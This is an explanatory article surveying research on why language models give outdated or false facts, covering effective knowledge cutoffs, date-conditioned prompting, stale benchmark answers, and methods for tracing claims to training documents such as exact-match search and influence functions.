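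Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the wording of whole articles, so it is only indirect evidence about any one fact. van Adrichem and colleagues used it to test Llama 3.1 8B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and found that the model best fitted Wikipedia as of May 2019. They treat the gap as an error in the method, because a second method based on verb tenses gave a date much closer to the stated cutoff. But the two methods may measure different things. Verb tenses seem to reflect how recent the training text is overall, whereas perplexity shows which version of an article dominates the training data, and the dominant version probably matters more for outdated answers.

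### Newer models

Questions about dated events test a model's knowledge more directly. Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which a model's answers suddenly worsened. For gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers worsened in February 2023 and again in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. Its refusal rate also rose at each drop, from 29% to 47% and then to 95%, so refusals may account for some of the decline.

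The most recent measurements are closer to the stated cutoffs. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked models 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. For each model, they estimated the month in which accuracy stopped falling and stayed low. It was March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, both matching the stated cutoffs. It was also June 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 April. Knowledge can become patchy well before accuracy levels off. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025.

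These results are consistent with the finding that effective cutoffs can be years early. Accounts of a new event have no older versions to compete with, while a Wikipedia article may have dozens in the corpus. A current model could therefore answer correctly about events from this spring and still give an outdated fact about a subject covered mostly by old pages.

### What happens after the cutoff

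Li, Wan and colleagues also asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies, accepting any figure within 5 cents or 10% of the correct one, whichever was larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87.3% of the time about results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31.3% of the time about results published after the decline ended. An older model, whose knowledge ended before both periods, also did worse on the later questions, by 9.3 percentage points. The later questions were therefore harder, but this explains only a small part of Sol's decline. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40.3% to 29.7%, about as much as the older model.

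The instructions required a number, so the models could not decline to answer. A wrong figure could be an earlier quarter's result or a guess, and the study does not distinguish between the two. It measures missing knowledge, which is only one condition for an outdated answer.

In medicine and law, an outdated answer is often a rule that used to apply. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on less protective US limits and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. This is a single, imperfect example, because a European limit does not replace an American one, but it shows that a question can depend on recent rules without containing a word like "current" or "latest". Programming questions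 have the same problem when a new version of a library removes a function that years of online code still use.

### Past holders and invented ones

A wrong answer about a fact that has changed may be outdated, or it may be wrong in some other way. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, separated outdated answers from other errors using 3,511 questions about who held a position in a given year. The positions were heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each holder's start and end dates came from Wikidata, as recorded in April 2026.

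For positions that had changed hands after a model's cutoff, the researchers sorted the wrong answers into three groups. Some named the person who held the position at the cutoff. For example, Llama 2 named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, after Shapiro had replaced him. Others named an earlier holder, and the rest named someone whom Wikidata does not list as a holder.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | Not a recorded holder |
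|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

The last group is the largest for every model, so most of these errors were not outdated answers. The models got most of the unchanged facts wrong too, which suggests that they knew little about many of the positions and were guessing. The ratio of outdated to invented answers is probably higher in larger models. Past holders account for 48% of the errors in the table for Gemma 2 9B and 27% for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with the same cutoff.

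### Why outdated answers sound sure

A model's confidence in an answer depends largely on how well its training text supports that answer. Pages that named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania support the answer "Wolf" as strongly in 2024, after he left office, as they did in 2022.

Elbadry and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, here the spread of a model's probability over words instead of meanings. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers naming an earlier holder and 2.93 for answers naming someone not recorded as a holder. The models were therefore somewhat less confident when they named an earlier holder than when they answered correctly, but the entropy values for the two groups overlapped a great deal. About 31% of the answers naming an earlier holder had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A filter that flagged answers above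 the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the answers naming an earlier holder.

The researchers then tested how well different methods detected changed facts. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eleven existing detectors, most based on confidence, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. One likely reason is that the models also guessed about many unchanged facts, so low confidence was common whether or not a fact had changed.

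Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state as it starts its answer. They trained it on questions labelled by whether the answer had changed and tested it on other facts. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model.

The models never received news of the changes, so the probe may instead have learned which facts are likely to have changed. A probe could also score well just by reading the year in the question, since only questions about years after the cutoff can involve a later change. The researchers therefore used only questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. This may not fully remove the shortcut, because a fact has had more time to change by 2026 than by 2024.

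In a stronger test, they asked two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' training cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff almost always gave the higher score (a probability of 0.975 to 0.998). The wording of the questions cannot explain this result. However, the researchers trained each model's probe separately, with labels based on that model's cutoff, so part of the difference could come from the labels.

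The models also seem to make little use of the information that the probe detects. Removing it from Llama 2's internal state changed none of 300 answers, and in Mistral and Llama 3.1 it changed fewer than 10% of answers. The study covers only small models and four kinds of position. Users of commercial chatbots also can't run such a probe, because it needs access to the model's internal state.

### Tests with expired answers

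Reference answers can go out of date too. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions whose answers change over time from five widely used tests of factual accuracy, then used a search system to find the answers as of July 2025. The share of reference answers that disagreed with the search results ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ, and was 37% in TruthfulQA. One test from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

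These percentages apply only to the time-sensitive questions, and some of the disagreements are probably search errors. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful because BoolQ's answers are yes or no, so a search system answering at random would disagree with only about half of them.

Tests with outdated answer keys mark models wrong for giving current answers. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test, GPT-4o mini gave the answer that a search had found, but the test marked it wrong.

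### How far search helps

Search can supply a newer fact if the system decides to search, finds a current page and uses what it says. A system that searches only when the model is unsure would miss many outdated answers, because the model is often confident in them. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that a model with search may not recognise that a question depends on recent information. This could easily happen with the question about blood lead.

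The page given to a model may itself be old. The BoolQ test comes with a passage for each question, and Jiang and colleagues compared models' answers with and without it. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 7B matched the up-to-date answer 2.7 percentage points more often than the test's old one. With the passage, it matched the old answer 12.2 points more often. Models may also ignore a good page, as Llama 2 sometimes did in the DynamicQA experiments.

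Even a system that always searches makes mistakes. Jiang and colleagues built one using GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 14B, and when people checked 105 of its answers, 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence it had found. Current chatbots probably do better. Search is likely to help most with subjects that have many recent pages, such as heads of government, and least where most of the available pages are as old as the training data.

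## Why does a model give the old answer when it has also learned the new one?

A model can also give an outdated answer when its training data does cover the change. In another test, van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 facts with a clear "most recent" answer, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. The models had only been pretrained, on data running to 2023. They gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. For the other 15%, they gave no answer that had ever been correct. Events like the Olympics get worldwide coverage, so the newer answers were almost certainly in the training data.

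### Why older answers have an advantage

Suppose this time that Mark Dunne ran Norvale Pumps for ten years until 2022, when Ines Roth succeeded him, and that the corpus ends in 2024. It contains 900 documents that name Dunne as chief executive and 150 that name Roth. That is 90 documents a year for Dunne and 75 for Roth, so his total is larger mostly because he held the post for five times as long. Under frequency matching, a model gives Dunne a probability of 86% and Roth 14%. At 75 documents a year, Roth would need 12 years in the post to match Dunne's total.

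Training does not correct this. Developers usually shuffle the corpus, so a page from 2015 can come after a page from 2024, and the model cannot infer a page's age from its position. Even an article announcing that Roth has replaced Dunne is only one document among more than a thousand.

Adding a year to the question changes the comparison. Suppose 80 of the documents also mention 2024. Of these, 70 name Roth, and the other 10 name Dunne because their writers copied an old company profile.

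| Question | Relevant documents naming Dunne | Relevant documents naming Roth | Probability of Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Norvale Pumps? | 900 | 150 | 14% |
| Who was the chief executive in 2024? | 10 | 70 | 88% |

The weights are the same in both rows. A real model separates documents less neatly, but it can give the newer answer when a question includes a date and the older one when it doesn't.

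*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) shows how models learn to use the year. Zhao and Zhu trained small models from scratch on biographies of 25,000 invented people whose details, such as their employers, changed between 2000 and 2024. Each biography began with its year. Models trained in chronological order were accurate about the period they had just seen and forgot the earlier ones. Models trained on the same biographies in shuffled order could answer questions about every period if the question named the year.

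Whether a model gives the old answer depends on how much the year helps it predict the next word during training. Let I be a person and an attribute, such as their employer, V the value of that attribute and Y the year. Using the year can reduce the model's loss by at most the conditional mutual information MI(V; Y | I), which measures how much Y reveals about V once I is known. In chronological text, neighbouring biographies of a person usually name the same employer, so this quantity is close to zero. In shuffled text, two employers of the same person can appear close together, and only the year distinguishes them. Many web pages state a fact without a year beside it, which gives the model much less information about when the fact was true.

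Models may keep a trace of the order in which they learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that fine-tuned models encode when they learned a piece of information, and that after further training they could report when they had learned it with 80% accuracy. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and an artificial dataset. In a shuffled corpus, the trace would reflect when the model trained on a page, which is unrelated to when someone wrote it.

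### Answers from years before the cutoff

Llama 2 already tended to answer from earlier years. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2 70B's stated cutoff is September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct ones for 2019.

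They then tried two ways to make the model give answers from a chosen year. One was a prompt that gave five example questions with answers from that time and ended with "as of" and the year. The other was further training on 5,000 questions with the chosen year's answers, without mentioning the year. The scores below measure how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

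| Llama 2 70B | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Prompt for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Training on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Training on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training the model towards 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%, and the prompt did nearly as well. The training probably brought out facts that the model already had. Zhao and colleagues picked training questions that the model had some chance of answering correctly, and took the test questions from different Wikipedia pages. The model did not improve more on test questions that resembled the training questions. When the training answers came from random years, the model's answers did not shift towards the present.

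Ordinary post-training did not have this effect. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, slightly below the original model.

These gains are large relative to a low starting point, but a score of 27.9 still means that most answers were wrong for 2022. The unchanged model reached 55.9 when scored against whichever year's answer fitted best. It therefore often gave an answer that had once been right, although some matches must be luck because each test question had about 17 different answers.

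Training could also shift the model towards older answers. A version trained on answers from 2010 did 2.8 times as well on that year's answers as the original model. Training worked best when the target year was 2019. Zhao and colleagues think this is because corpora contain too little text about the most recent years, but they could not check because Llama 2's training data is not public. Their explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that old copies of Wikipedia articles can outnumber new ones in a corpus.

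### Does the model know the newer answer?

A low score for 2022 could mean that the model never learned the 2022 answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to distinguish missing knowledge from a preference for the older of two known facts. They used Wikidata to collect 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They required the former holder to have served at least 180 days, so that people had time to write about them.

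They tested four open models that had only been pretrained:

1. They asked an undated question, such as who the head of state of France is, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the former and the newer holder's names. They averaged over tokens so that long names were not at a disadvantage.
2. They asked again with a date from the newer holder's time in office.
3. They kept only the records in which the model, given the date, assigned the newer name an average probability of at least about 5% per token. They treated the other newer facts as unknown to the model.
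4. Among the records they kept, they counted a conflict when the model favoured the older name without the date and the newer name with it.

| Model | Older name favoured, all records | Records kept in step 3 | Conflicts among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

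The percentages in the first column are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models probably knew nothing about many of the positions, so their choice between two names was often arbitrary. The last column is better evidence that a model can know both answers and favour the older one, but this happened for at most about one in ten known changes.

Even this lower rate may include some noise, because rewording a question can change the answer in either direction when a model is almost evenly split between two answers. In the smallest model, the date switched 2.4% of all records from the older name to the newer one and about 1.9% (by subtraction from the published totals) the other way. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 7.3% and about 2.8%, so the date had a clearer effect there. The 5% threshold is also a loose test of knowledge, since a common name might reach it by chance.

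When Hossain and colleagues put "In" and the year in front of the undated question, the models switched to the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Telling the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42%. This is what we would expect from the Norvale example, because many documents connect a name with a year, but an old page and a new page can both describe their subject as current.

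The 61% to 81% range overstates how much adding a date would help in general. A record counted as a conflict only if one dated wording had already brought out the newer name, so the range is the share of these records in which a second dated wording did the same. Across all 8,746 records, the newer name won only 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often when a date was added.

The researchers also chose a year when they knew the newer holder was in office. A user who adds today's date may name a year that rarely appears in the training text.

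The benefit also did not appear when the models wrote their own answers. They named the newer holder in 1% to 15% of the held-out conflict cases with the year in front of the question, and in 0% to 21% without it. Models that have only been pretrained often continue a question without answering it. When asked for Sri Lanka's head of state, for example, one replied that it is the President. Chat models would handle the questions better, but the study did not include any. People also have not finished checking the sample of 200 records that the researchers set aside for an audit.

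### Changing the answer from inside the model

Hossain and colleagues then altered the models' internal states to find where in the network a date takes effect. They ran the dated question, saved one layer's state at the last token, and pasted it into the same layer while running the undated question. At the best layer for each model, this switched the answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of the conflict cases. It had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers.

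The model therefore seems to choose between the two names in the upper part of the network, as in the experiments by Pham and colleagues with contradictory biographies. But by those layers, the state from the dated question may already contain most of the newer answer. The experiment shows where the model chooses a name, but not why the undated question leads to the older one.

In a second experiment, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's states for questions with and without a date. They added this difference to the model's state during an undated question to test whether a date shifts the state in a similar direction across questions. As a control, they added a random change of the same size.

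| Model | Switched by the average effect of a date | Switched by a random change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The common direction mattered a lot in the two Qwen models but only a little in the other two. A random change switched 18% to 31% of the answers, which suggests many of these preferences for the older name were slight. In every model, writing the year in the question worked better than the average change.

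The researchers could not reliably predict which questions would produce a conflict. Their classifier had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A developer could instead put a date in every prompt. On a set of questions without a conflict, adding the date left 93% to 98% of the answers unchanged.

### Is frequency the cause?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give older facts because those facts appeared more often in the training data. They did not test this directly, since they did not count how often each name appears in any training corpus. They compared models of different sizes and families, which also differ in their training text and cutoffs.

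One of their results does fit the explanation. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Under this explanation, conflicts should be most common when the model has learned the newer name but the older one still appears in more text. That is less likely after a much earlier change, because documents naming the newer holder have had years to accumulate, or after a change close to the cutoff, because the newer holder may hardly appear at all.

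There is better evidence that a model is more likely to recall facts that appear more often in its training corpus. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an OLMo model through six stages of pretraining and found that this link appeared early and strengthened over time.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They marked which people, places and things each passage mentioned, including by pronoun or nickname, then counted the passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital. This count predicted the models' accuracy better than the subject's popularity did.

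They then tested the largest model at regular intervals. Between tests, the model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. Over the whole run, it forgot 5.2% of the facts found in more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those found in ten or fewer. It learned the most in the last stretch of training, when the weight updates were smallest. The best period for learning came later for facts about countries than for facts about religion.

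Frequency therefore cannot be the whole explanation, even for facts with only one answer. It also matters when a fact appears in training and how the text expresses it. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that explicitly named both halves of the fact. A page that refers to Roth only as "the new boss" may do less to teach the model her name than one that states it.

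The experiment provides little evidence about how old and new answers compete, because a single copy of Wikipedia mostly gives one answer to each question. But Gottesman and colleagues tested how easily a false answer in the prompt overrides what a model has learned. For instance, they stated that the capital of France is Rome, then asked the model to complete a sentence about France's capital. The model was less likely to repeat the false answer when the true one had often appeared with the subject in training. If this holds for outdated facts, it would be hard to stop a model from naming a former office-holder who appears on thousands of training pages, even by putting the right name in the prompt.

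### Training a model further on the newer facts

A model that has seen too few documents stating the newer fact can be trained on more of them, but in Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, the gains from doing this did not last. The study took about 9,200 Wikipedia articles related to 100 people and places from OLMo's training corpus and replaced each with its January 2025 version. It then trained three models on the new versions and asked them ten questions about each person or place after every pass through the articles.

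OLMo 7B reached its best score, up to 49%, after the second pass, about 8 points above its starting level. The score then declined, although the model's perplexity on the text kept improving. Models learned the answers about some people and places, lost them and sometimes learned them again. Most of the gains were on subjects that the original corpus mentioned often. The models learned little about other subjects and soon lost what they had learned.

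More repetition eventually made the result worse. Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 passes on only the main articles about the 100 subjects. Its score rose from about 30% before this training to a peak of 37% to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23%. This suggests that the number of repetitions alone does not determine which answer the model gives.

This does not show that the model had gone back to its older answers. Many of the questions were about facts that had not changed, and the study does not report whether the model gave the outdated answer when it lost another. The same training reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated tests from 50% to below 30%, so it may simply have damaged the model. The method trained a small set of additional weights on a small set of articles, which is very different from training a new model on a fresh corpus.

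In all three models, supplying the right article with the question produced better results than the extra training did at its best. On subjects that the corpus mentioned less often, OLMo scored 61% with the article and 42% with the extra training.

Further training may work better when the text keeps the old fact and states when it was true. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models on updated facts together with questions about the earlier ones, then used pairs of better and worse answers to teach them which fact held when. Its score for giving the old fact when a question named the old period rose from 0.782 to 0.954 out of 1. Methods that edit a fact directly in the weights reached at most 0.303. A standard version of the training on pairs lowered the overall score to 0.738, below the result of the further training alone, because most pairs differed only in style and the model learned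 to avoid facts it had just learned.

Training a model on text in chronological order can also make later updates faster. In Zhao and Zhu's experiments, models trained this way needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a changed or new fact than models trained on shuffled text. The chronologically trained models had forgotten much of the past, so Zhao and Zhu also designed an ordering to preserve facts that rarely change while keeping current ones easy to update. Their models had at most 682 million parameters, and every biography in the training data came with a reliable date. To order a web corpus this way, a developer would first have to find out when each page was written, and many pages have no date.

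## How can a false claim be traced to the documents behind it?

Frequency can explain an outdated answer only if the old answer is more common in the training text than the current one. To check that, or to find the source of any other false claim, researchers need a model whose full training data is public, such as OLMo or Pythia. OLMo's developers also release checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intermediate points in training. Researchers can change the text that came after a checkpoint and resume training from there.

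When a model's training data isn't public, researchers can search a stand-in corpus, as Ravichander and colleagues did for Llama. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) compared text written by Llama 2 with The Pile and found many matching word sequences, which were slightly longer for larger models. These matches don't show that Meta trained Llama 2 on The Pile, since many phrases are common across the web.

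Searching a stand-in corpus can give stronger evidence that a claim was in the training data than that it was absent. If hundreds of pages in one Common Crawl selection repeat a claim, other selections from the same archive probably contain it too.

The other option for a closed model is to give it the opening of a passage and see whether it completes the rest, as DFRLab did with an article from RT. Even a word-for-word completion does not prove that the passage was in the training data. In one test in *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), the model completed 74.4% of the sequences exactly, although none appeared in that form in its training text.

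### Searching for the exact words

Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, uses a sorted index called a suffix array because reading trillions of tokens for every search would take too long. For example, the eight words "the bridge by the mill by the river" have eight suffixes, each running from one of the words to the end. In alphabetical order, the suffixes begin at words 2, 3, 6, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7. The two that start with "by the" begin at words 3 and 6, and they are next to each other in the list. All occurrences of a phrase form one block in any such list, so the software only has to find where the block begins and ends. It can do this by repeatedly halving the list. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings.

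The index stores 7 bytes per token. Building it for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting how often a phrase appears takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Anyone can search Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4 through a public website.

OLMoTrace uses an extended version of this engine to match a whole answer against the 3.2 billion documents on which an OLMo model trained:

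1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so long stretches with rare words rank highest.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
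4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, using both the question and the answer.

The first step is fast because the entries are sorted. For each word of the answer, OLMoTrace looks up the text from that word to the end. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but one of the two entries next to where it would be sorted begins with the longest match from that word. One lookup per word is therefore enough. The first three steps took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

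In OLMoTrace's fact-checking case study, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the words and listed documents that contained them. For most web documents, a user can also find the original address. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the context and the source, because words can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable. The claim is true, so the case shows how a person can check a statement but does not test whether the tool exposes a false one. OLMoTrace would highlight a false claim in the same way if ten websites repeated it.

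The retrieved documents are also often irrelevant. GPT-4o rated the top document as relevant in 63.3% of 98 conversations, and even a relevant document can contradict the answer.

### Counting names that occur together

An exact search for a claim misses documents that word it differently. Researchers can instead count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as "Norvale" and "Dunne". Infini-gram supports searches that combine phrases in this way.

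A raw count can mislead because some names appear everywhere. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, dealt with this by comparing counts. They had OLMo 7B complete sentences about what neighbours from 110 cultures eat and wear, then searched Dolma for each item it named. A document counted towards a link between, say, Japan and miso soup if it met one of two conditions:

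- The two terms were within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most the model could read at once, and the document mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures together.
- The two terms were within two sentences of each other, and the document mentioned Japan at least half as often as all other cultures together.

They divided the number of these documents by the number that mentioned miso soup and compared the results across cultures. If one culture's share was far higher than the rest, they treated the link as memorised from the corpus. By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items it named. It also described Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos, which the corpus associates with Japan. This kind of error can arise even if no document says Koreans wear kimonos, so comparing cultures can reveal it when a search for the claim finds nothing.

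Nadkarni and colleagues found that only a fraction of the documents naming both halves of a fact could be used to answer a question about it, though most were broadly relevant. Counting only single sentences that name both halves can miss useful documents. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every sentence that named both the subject and the answer from Persian training text, and the model still gave many correct answers in Persian. Its score fell to that of the original English model only after every sentence naming the subject was removed, probably because a document can name the subject in one sentence and the answer in another.

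### How a match can mislead

Suppose a model generates the sentence "Mark Dunne is the chief executive of Norvale Pumps", although he is the finance director and has never been chief executive. Five documents in a small corpus mention him.

| Document | Exact match | Names Dunne and Norvale | Makes the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade directory: "Mark Dunne is the chief executive of Norvale Pumps." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
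| Correction: "We wrongly stated that Mark Dunne is the chief executive of Norvale Pumps." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local newspaper: "Norvale, which Dunne has led since 2019, is hiring." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Business blog: "The pump maker's boss, Mark Dunne, opened the fair." | No | No | Yes |
| Annual report: "Mark Dunne, Norvale's finance director, reports to chief executive Ines Roth." | No | Yes | No |

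The exact search finds the directory and the correction that debunks it, but misses the newspaper and the blog, which make the directory's claim in other words. BM25 cannot distinguish the directory from the correction, since both contain all the words of the answer.

A search for both names finds four documents, two of which make the claim. Adding "chief executive" to the search makes the result worse, because it drops the newspaper, which makes the claim, and keeps the correction and the annual report, which do not. Only one of the three remaining documents makes the claim. A comparison like the one for food and clothing would show a strong link between Dunne and Norvale, which is correct because he works there, but the count does not show what job the documents give him.

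Someone has to read the documents, or have a language model read them, to sort the claims from the corrections.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested whether tracing methods can tell documents that contain an answer from "anti-documents", which cover the same topic without the facts needed for the answer. They trained models further on an invented encyclopedia, so they knew which documents contained each answer. A good tracing method should rank the anti-documents low. A method that combined text search with evidence from the model's internal state beat the best text search in most comparisons.

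### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions estimate how the probability of a claim would change if the model had trained without one document. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model once for every document, which is impossible for a corpus of billions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard shortcut as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

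Here z is the training document, q is the claim and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the document pulled the weights.
- H⁻¹ turns that pull into a distance, because the weights move further where the loss curve is flat.
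- ∇L(q) turns the movement into a change in the loss on the claim.

The score divided by the number of documents estimates how much the claim's loss would rise if the document were absent, so a positive score means the document supported the claim.

We can check the formula on a model trained on ten sentences about Norvale, seven naming Dunne as chief executive and three naming Roth. The model has a single weight w and gives Dunne a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 70% after training. The gradient is −0.3 for a sentence that names Dunne and 0.7 for one that names Roth, and H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

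| Sentence removed | Influence on "Dunne" | Estimated probability of Dunne | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One naming Dunne | (−0.3 × −0.3) / 0.21 = 0.43 | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| One naming Roth | (−0.3 × 0.7) / 0.21 = −1.0 | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The estimates are close to the true values. Each Roth sentence also has more influence than each Dunne sentence, because the model already gave Dunne a high probability and learned less from each additional Dunne sentence. A single page that repeats a popular falsehood could therefore get a low score, even though thousands of such pages together caused the claim.

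### What the approximations cost

A large model doesn't meet the conditions that make the formula work so well here. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train neural networks that far. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the usual mathematical fixes also change what the score measures, so it no longer corresponds exactly to removing a document.

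The other obstacle is the size of H, which would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Researchers replace H with something smaller or, in the simplest method, GradSim, leave it out and compare only the gradients.

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used for their tracing, works in these steps:

1. It computes the gradient for each training passage and scales down the weights whose gradients are usually large.
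2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are.
3. It corrects these numbers with a simplified version of H, which also reduces the effect of the question's wording.
4. It scales each list of numbers to the same length. Otherwise long, irrelevant passages tend to come out on top.
5. It does the same for the claim and ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match.

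The stored numbers for C4's 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 would need about 750 terabytes. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) kept the gradients for its questions, each as large as the model itself, in memory and scored only a sample of the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues chose exact matching for OLMoTrace because they considered influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens.

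### Do the most influential documents state the fact?

The passages that TrackStar ranks highest often don't state the fact being traced. Chang and colleagues tested it on 5,415 facts, and at least one of its top ten passages stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for BM25's top ten.

They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. TrackStar's passages raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, while BM25's raised it by 0.83. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those TrackStar retrieved had more effect than even sentences known to state the fact (0.90 points against 0.52).

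This is good evidence that text can move a model towards an answer without stating it. However, the test measures the effect of repeating a passage at the end of training, which may differ from its effect the first time. The model may have learned a common fact so early that another page about it changes little.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and studied the facts that only the model with the full text had learned. The supporting sentences should therefore have been influential. But among the ten sentences ranked highest by K-FAC, the method that worked most consistently across their tests, only 19% named both halves of the fact and 66% named just one. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to the scaling in step 4 of the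 kind of procedure above, because it increases the weight of a single name in a very short text.

The three methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% of the top ten containing the pattern. So the poor result for facts may be due as much to how models learn facts as to the methods. The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once.

Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar ranked as most influential stated the fact being traced more often as models grew and trained for longer. But when they traced wrong answers, most of the influential passages matched the answer or the subject only in part.

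### Adding text during training

Controlled insertion starts with documents instead of a claim. Researchers add chosen documents to the training data, train the model, and compare it with a model trained without them. Training a model from scratch for each question is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into a single run. They trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments changed 1.8% of those tokens.

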